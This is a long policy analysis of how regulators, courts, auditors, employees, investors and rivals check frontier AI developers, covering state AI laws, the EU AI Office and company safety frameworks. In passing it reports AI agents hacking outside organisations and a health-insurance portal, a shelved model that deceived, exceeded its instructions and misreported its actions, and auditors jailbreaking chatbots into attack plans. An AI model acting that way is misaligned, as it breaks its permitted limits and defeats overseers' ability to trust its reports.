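Auditors and the SEC, which have the most direct duty to catch this kind of fraud, were together the first to expose it in only about 17% of cases. This is good evidence for having many kinds of overseer, but it doesn't show how many frauds would have stayed hidden without any one group, since someone else might have found the same fraud a month later. The share of cases credited to each group is also somewhat uncertain, because Dyck and colleagues inferred most of the short-sellers' cases from unusual trading, and employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

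People with access to evidence of fraud often had good reason to keep quiet. Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Auditors lost the account half the time when they exposed a client's fraud, and about 15% of the time when another outsider exposed it. Financial rewards seem to encourage people to come forward. Under US law, a person who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15–30% of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care, where the government is a major customer. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere, with no sign of more frivolous suits.

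Legal duties may help as well. After Enron's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for auditors and gave whistleblowers more protection, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, while the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Several reforms took effect around the same time, so nobody can separate their effects, but protecting whistleblowers' jobs does not appear to have been enough. An AI company that wants to hide a dangerous test result would probably have most to fear from its own staff, but they would face similar pressures.

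### What the cases needed in order to succeed

| Case | Who found the problem | Who publicised it | Who changed the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | German doctors and the manufacturer, by November 1961 | Taussig from April 1962, *The Washington Post* in July | Congress, October 1962 |
| Car safety | Crash researchers, from the early 1950s | Nader in November 1965, then reporters and senators | Congress, September 1966 |
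| 737 MAX | A Boeing test pilot, 2012 | Crash investigators and reporters, from November 2018 | Congress, December 2020 |
| Facebook | The company's researchers, by 2019 | Haugen and *The Wall Street Journal*, September 2021 | The EU, October 2022; no comparable US federal law by the end of 2024 |

In the first three cases, the knowledge took longer to reach the public than lawmakers then took to respond. The difference was greatest for car safety, where more than a decade of research came before a political response that took nine months. Earlier disclosure would therefore have saved more time than faster legislation, except in the Facebook case.

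Visible harm helped these checks work, but people also had to be able to trace the harm to the product. Thalidomide caused a rare and striking deformity, but it took years to establish the link, partly because the drug had so little effect on the mothers. Car crashes were visible to everyone, but most people blamed the driver. Instagram's effects on teenagers are even harder to isolate because so much else in their lives changes at the same time. Many harms from AI, such as poor advice spread over millions of conversations, would probably resemble Instagram's more than thalidomide's.

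The checks also depended on someone having access to the evidence. Kelsey had it because the law required Merrell to submit it, which is more dependable than waiting for an employee like Haugen to copy documents. But Kelsey saw only what the application contained, so she knew nothing about most of the doctors who had samples of the drug.

Finally, a public body needed to have the power to act already. The FDA could withhold approval while it waited for better evidence. Congress had to create equivalent powers over cars, and in the Facebook case US senators could do little at first except hold hearings. The 737 MAX case shows that these conditions are not always sufficient. After the Lion Air crash the harm was plain, the FAA had its own alarming risk estimate, and it could have grounded the fleet that day. But it also needed enough independence from Boeing to use that power.

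### Are these just the cases that somebody noticed?

Famous cases are a biased sample because they include only failures that someone discovered. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data, which exclude frauds that nobody caught and those that companies stopped early. Later research tried to estimate what was missing by using the downfall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to change auditors and came under heavy suspicion, and more of their past misconduct came to light than at similar companies. The comparison implies that employees, journalists, regulators and investors together normally uncover only about a third of corporate frauds.

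Checks on the polygraph, or lie detector, worked in the courts but failed in hiring. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the device's spread after 1921, when a police officer in California first used an improved version on a real crime. Judges soon kept its results out of court because scientists did not generally accept them. Nobody screened employers' use of it in this way, and by 1983 they and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring. Congress did not ban most private employers from using polygraphs until 1988, 67 years after that first case. The evidence against the polygraph was public for much of that time, but nobody had both the power and the will to stop employers from using it.

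A related objection is that these checks produce laws only after many people have suffered, which is largely true of the four cases. Even the FDA's power to hold back thalidomide came from a 1938 law that Congress passed after a poisonous medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, had killed more than 100 Americans.

Genetic engineering provides at least one good counterexample. In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that they might create dangerous microbes. A group of biologists publicly called for a voluntary halt to the research, and a conference at Asilomar, California, proposed safety rules in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, turned these into official guidelines in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then set up its own review board, which met twice a week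 that autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. As Issues in Science and Technology points out, Cambridge later became a major centre of biotechnology, so the delay evidently did not drive the industry away.

These rules were introduced before any known disaster, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The researchers themselves warned about the risks of their work, and many depended on a public funder that could set conditions. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately and compete to release products, which makes a voluntary halt much harder to sustain.

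The selection of cases can hide the harm that checks do as well as their failures. Kelsey became a national hero for holding back a harmful drug. A reviewer who holds back a useful drug just as stubbornly may also cause deaths, but nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

A better test compares similar places with and without a given check, as researchers have done with newspaper closures and with a trial of auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Thalidomide allows a rough comparison. Taussig estimated that the drug had affected as many as 6,000 babies in Germany, where it was on sale, against about 17 known cases in the United States, where it was not. That difference is too large to be explained by which stories people happen to remember. It mainly supports giving one agency the power to refuse approval, as supporters of a strong central regulator would expect. Supporters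 of distributed oversight can point to the samples in doctors' offices, which the FDA did not start tracing until Taussig, an outsider, came back from Germany.

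## What can public bodies check?

The Food and Drug Administration could keep thalidomide off the market because a 1938 law made drug companies prove that a product was safe before selling it. No American agency has that power over a new AI model. Public bodies can still do three things that companies, reporters and charities cannot: set rules before harm occurs, force companies to hand over information, and punish them. Legislatures write the rules, and regulators gather information and supervise. Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, bring cases on the public's behalf, and courts decide them.

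### Legislatures: the three state laws

Congress has left the safety of frontier AI largely to the states. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation (Daily Herald). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

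All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

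The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

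A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which contains its own rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do if it finds them. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

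| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
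| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, in which companies write the rules and the state enforces them, except that none of the three states has to approve the rules first. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but not because the framework is weak. It can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic weakened its safety pledge in February 2026, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

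The reporting duty has short deadlines but a narrow scope. A "critical safety incident" generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report that its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had broken into another organisation's computers if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived the developer.

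The states will also keep most of what they learn confidential. California exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, and will publish only anonymised totals. This protects trade secrets and avoids publicising security flaws, but it also prevents reporters and non-profits from checking whether officials responded sensibly to a report.

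#### Whistleblowers and auditors

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must report to the authorities or to a suitable person inside the company. An engineer with a different job who notices a danger may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws. Neither state's AI provisions protect someone who goes to a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did.

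Within those limits, California's protection is strong. An employee who sues only has to show that reporting the danger probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. This protection matters because employees who expose fraud usually suffer for it, as Dyck and colleagues found.

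Only Illinois requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and let it see unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may black out parts of the audit report before the state sees it. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

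Qualified auditors may be scarce. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

#### How the laws became milder

The legislatures softened two of these laws considerably before they took effect. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from its whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York's maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual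 revenue for the smallest company that could face one, and a far smaller share for the leading developers, so a company would probably worry more about the publicity than the money.

It is hard to say whether this was capture or ordinary compromise. Anthropic, AI safety groups and labour organisations all supported SB 53, and a harsher bill might not have passed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law's approach as starting with structured transparency and building up evidence for later regulation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the regime "foundational but limited". Both assessments can be right if legislators use the evidence to write stricter rules.

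### Regulators: the European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting a regulator order changes to a model or take it off the market. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that could pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

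The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and require companies to correct problems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

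The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for firms that build on other companies' models. McCubbins and Schwartz call such channels "fire alarms" because they let others report problems, in this case to a regulator that can investigate.

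*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October a senior commissioner disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions concerned two cases from the summer in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient, and its inquiry might have ended there had it relied on voluntary disclosure alone.

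It is less clear whether the Act applies to these cases at all. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether they cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If it does not cover models that are still being tested, Europe's strongest AI regulator has little power over models at the stage when their developers know least about them.

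The EU AI Office is also small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Amendments have also added to its workload. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they gave the office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This makes clear who is responsible, but leaves fewer authorities to step in if the office is slow or wrong.

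Other parts of the Act will apply later than planned. The rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems were due in August 2026, but CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* gives a new date of 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products have been delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

### Government testers and auditors

The US federal government relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins note. On 29 September, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory.

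A centre inside the Commerce Department does the testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador who campaigns for stricter AI laws, also objects that the testing is secret. The FDA handles thousands of products, so the budgets are not strictly comparable, but a 210-fold difference is hard to explain by workload alone.

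Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and started with much more money. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, which recruited researchers from leading AI companies. But it too can test models before release only if developers agree, because the government gave it no legal power to insist. Companies can benefit from such institutes because they get a skilled outside opinion and can fix faults quietly. But the institutes are weak forums in Bovens's terms, because they can ask questions and form a judgement but can't stop a company from releasing the model anyway.

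Auditors can avoid the problem of access by testing publicly available systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported tests of this kind in November 2026, so it did not have to rely on the companies' own safety reports. According to Kornbluh, its investigators posed as would-be attackers and got four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to produce workable plans for serious attacks, each in under 12 hours. Since all four failed, the fault probably lies in the industry's methods rather than in one careless firm.

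The tests do not show how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker, who might have found similar information elsewhere. The GAO cannot fine an AI company or order it to change a product, so its findings have an effect only if Congress or someone else acts on them.

### When a government has to wait to be told

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

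Australia had a health department, privacy laws and police, but they were of no use for about three months because nobody in government knew there was anything to investigate. If the effects had been serious, those months would have been the time to limit them.

A deadline like those in the American state laws would not necessarily have helped. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe that one has happened. A developer that monitors its agents poorly may not notice an incident for months and could still meet the deadline. An intrusion with minor effects might not count as a critical safety incident at all. The reports also go to American state offices, which may pass them to other public bodies but have no duty to warn the owner of the affected computers.

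Part of the remedy is a broader duty to report unauthorised access, whether or not it injures anyone, and to tell the victim. The other part is for governments to monitor their own systems, since an intrusion leaves traces there as well as in the developer's records. A government that finds these traces does not have to wait for the developer's account, and can check that account against them.

### Attorneys general, courts and private lawsuits

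Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. This spares companies from many claims and gives one official clear responsibility, but a violation may go unpunished if the attorney general lacks staff or needs the company's goodwill. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, a public-interest group could bring the case instead.

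Attorneys general can also use older, broader laws, such as those on consumer protection and public nuisance, and California has already sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In a case like this, an attorney general can ask the court to order a company to change its behavior, which may matter more than a capped fine.

People harmed by AI can also go to court themselves. The state laws leave existing remedies in place, so a victim can still argue that a company was negligent or sold a defective product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI stopped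 open-ended chats for under-18s that November and agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Private lawsuits add a check that does not depend on an official deciding to act. Once a judge lets a case proceed, the company must normally give the other side relevant internal documents and let its staff be questioned under oath. Few reporters or researchers get that kind of access. Lawsuits also compensate victims, which regulatory fines rarely do, and a company may change its product to avoid being sued again. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the parents of a teenager sued it in August 2025. Publicity and pressure from legislators were building at the same time, so the lawsuit was only part of the reason for the change.

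The settlement in Garcia's case meant that no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, and documents can stay private when a case ends this way. Lawsuits also need a victim who can show who caused the harm, which is difficult when many people are each harmed a little or several firms contributed to the product. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, expressly lets developers argue that somebody else was responsible. The threat of damages is even weaker for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one.

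### How far should people rely on the state?

Supporters of state action can point out that the other groups usually need it in the end, because only a public body can stop a company that is willing to put up with criticism. A law can also bind all competitors, which a well-meaning company cannot do alone. Anthropic cited its competitors when it weakened its pledge, and such a law would remove that reason. Kornbluh adds that makers of cars, aircraft and drugs must follow safety rules written by others, while AI companies have repeatedly promised to police themselves, most recently in a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026.

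Critics of state action first object that officials lack technical knowledge. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, observe that technical expertise lies largely with private firms, whose engineers make the detailed design choices. A legislator who sets a threshold or prescribes a test has to guess whether it will still make sense when the law takes effect. A bad guess binds the whole industry, whereas one company's mistake leaves its rivals free to do better. Mulligan and Bamberger still want the state to govern AI, but through existing agencies in the fields they already understand, and with more technical staff, rather than through one central AI regulator.

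Laws also take time to pass. For *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) interviewed 49 people from industry and government and analysed 150 AI bills from a single two-year Congress. They found that Congress lacked the will and urgency to act, and that states were filling the gap with a patchwork of rules. Many of the industry leaders feared that heavy-handed rules would slow progress and weaken the United States against its competitors, though some admitted in private that voluntary commitments were not enough. Carvão and colleagues propose that government, industry and civil society agree on standards and that competing private auditors check whether companies meet them, but they concede that such auditors hardly exist yet.

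The AI laws that American states have passed mostly require large companies to write down what they do and to report disasters. The fear that regulation will hold back innovation is much less convincing against these laws than against a licensing system, where a cautious official might delay a model that would have helped to cure diseases. Latham & Watkins, which advises large AI companies, expects that developers already complying in California and New York will need no significant new spending for the Illinois law for more than a year.

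There is more evidence for the charges of slowness and ignorance. Money and better pay would reduce the ignorance, and governments have barely tried, judging by budgets as small as $10 million. Slowness is harder to fix because some of it is deliberate. Hearings, votes and appeals take time, but they also restrain the state. An AI regulator that could act overnight could also use that speed against a company that had annoyed the government, which is what Anthropic believes the Pentagon did to it. Independence from politicians would help, but Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

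## What can AI companies check in themselves and in one another?

A developer can act much faster than a legislature or a court. It sees its own test results first, and if they are bad it can cancel a release the same day, without a vote or an appeal. This is why companies can be counted as a check, even though the other groups exist mainly to restrain them. But the managers who receive a warning are often the people who would lose most from a delay. Several other groups in and around a company can push managers towards caution, although few of them can stop a release.

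| Who | What they can stop | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Managers applying a safety framework | Training, release or internal use of any model | They can ask for the framework to be changed |
| The board or its safety committee | A release; the board can also dismiss the chief executive | They depend on managers for information |
| Employees | Little alone; a great deal if most threaten to leave | Confidentiality rules and fear of dismissal |
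| Business customers | Their own purchases | They care mainly about harm to themselves |
| Investors | New funding | They profit from fast growth |
| Insurers | Their own cover | They have few past claims from which to set a price |
| Rivals | Nothing directly, though they can win customers and staff | Fear that the other company will retaliate |

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model was worse than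 its predecessor at staying within the scope it was given and at reporting what it had done during a task.

No American regulator could have refused the release, and a lawsuit would have had to wait until somebody was harmed. OpenAI also gave up something valuable. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help, an ability that makes up much of what AI companies now sell.

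The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI still had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. It was also under heavy outside pressure after its agents had hacked other organisations. On 29 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress included "sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

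That same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu, 2026). If the report is right, OpenAI failed to act on one set of warnings and then acted on another within the same year. A company's ability to spot problems first is useful only if someone with authority takes those problems seriously.

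### Safety frameworks, and the pledge Anthropic dropped

A safety framework is meant to settle such decisions before there is a finished product and a launch date to defend. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

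The original policy was a set of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help people make biological weapons, then Anthropic had to have the safeguards against misuse and theft that the policy specified. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

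Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists: what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

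Anthropic's main reason for giving up its pledge to pause is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before it ever had to pause.

Another reason is that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration would have triggered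 expensive safeguards or a pause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, replies that it was a mistake to make such specific commitments and that ambitious goals work better.

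Williams and Freund started out closer to the critics' view. They thought the pledge had made a reckless release more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new disclosures. But a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was not matching them. Many people had taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In the end Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would probably not have followed.

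That seems right about honesty, but the new policy is a weaker check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. It sets the goals and judges its own progress, so Williams and Freund say it is largely "grading its own homework".

Two promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions before going ahead. The second promise lapses as soon as one of those competitors can't make the argument, and Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

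This is much like the prisoner's dilemma that Ayres and Braithwaite describe between a factory and a regulatory agency, except that no company has a regulator's power to punish the others. Williams and Freund therefore argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### Boards and safety committees

A framework restrains managers only if someone above them enforces it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and the company reinstated him within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. They had the legal power to remove him but lacked the support from staff and investors to make the decision last.

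Since September 2024, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release. Just Security points out that the committee's decisions are not public, and that it did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, some from former employees. The committee may have had good reasons to allow the features, but because it works in private, outsiders cannot tell how closely it examined them.

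Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, and their organisations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to existing risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, which gives the Trust something close to a veto in such cases.

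This does better on Madison's tests than a committee of ordinary directors, because the trustees do not profit from a release. But the board only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy.

### Employees who object

Directors and trustees know mostly what managers tell them, while employees see the work. This helps to explain why employees topped Dyck and colleagues' list of those who first exposed fraud. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, and to more than one person, so that nobody has to complain to the official responsible for the problem. It also rules out contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

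How many employees know enough to object also matters. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share the complete reports with at least 200 people and to give the others a version with minimal redactions. The change reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people able to notice if a public version is misleading.

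On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

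The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect some information, since a careless disclosure could reveal a security flaw. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators. California's whistleblower law may not protect them, because it covers reports to the authorities or inside the company.

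Other employees left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

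Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, then urged others to follow, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A resignation is a credible warning because it usually costs the person a lot of money. But it also removes someone who might have caught the next problem, and if everyone who worries about safety leaves, fewer people at the company will raise objections. Bengio's advice therefore seems strongest for people whose managers have stopped listening.

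A joint letter, such as the 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier", lets people speak up without resigning. A company would also find it harder to dismiss many signatories than three researchers. The events of November 2023 suggest how much power staff have when nearly all of them act together, though they used it then to bring back a chief executive.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Business customers can put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy. In 2023 Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential code into the chatbot. A few months later OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. The pressure worked because customers wanted to protect their own secrets. They have much less reason to refuse a product that works well for them but endangers somebody else.

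Investors can withhold money, and companies must warn them of serious risks before selling shares to the public. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so safety concerns had evidently not cut off its funding.

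There is some evidence that investors gain from better oversight. Just Security cites a study of 52 listed American companies, which found that those with formal accountability structures had steadier share prices. The structures may not be the cause, because well-run companies may be more likely to have both.

Insurers have a more direct reason to care about harm to third parties, since they may have to pay for it. They could demand tests before agreeing to cover an AI product, or charge careless companies more. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion gives the customer a reason to be careful, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect anything.

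### When would a rival speak up?

Rival developers have the expertise to find faults that customers and insurers would miss. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions. But the two companies ran these tests by agreement, on models already on sale, and neither could make the other fix anything.

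A company has most to gain from exposing a rival's fault when no other company shares it, customers can verify it, and the company's own models have no similar problems. When all the leading models share a fault, exposing it would also embarrass the accuser and might bring stricter rules for everyone. The Government Accountability Office found this kind of shared weakness in four leading chatbots, whose safeguards were all easy to defeat. A developer could not have won many customers by announcing this weakness in its competitors' models when its own had it too.

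Fear of retaliation can also keep rivals quiet about each other's faults, through the same tit-for-tat that sustains cooperation between a firm and its regulator. Suppose, for illustration, that a company could win $30 million of business by exposing a rival, but the rival would retaliate by exposing the company's own faults, costing it $20 million a year from the following year. Speaking up pays only if the company values a dollar a year from now at less than 60 cents today, because at 60 cents the future losses would equal the $30 million gain. A company desperate for customers might discount the future that heavily, but a more patient one would stay silent.

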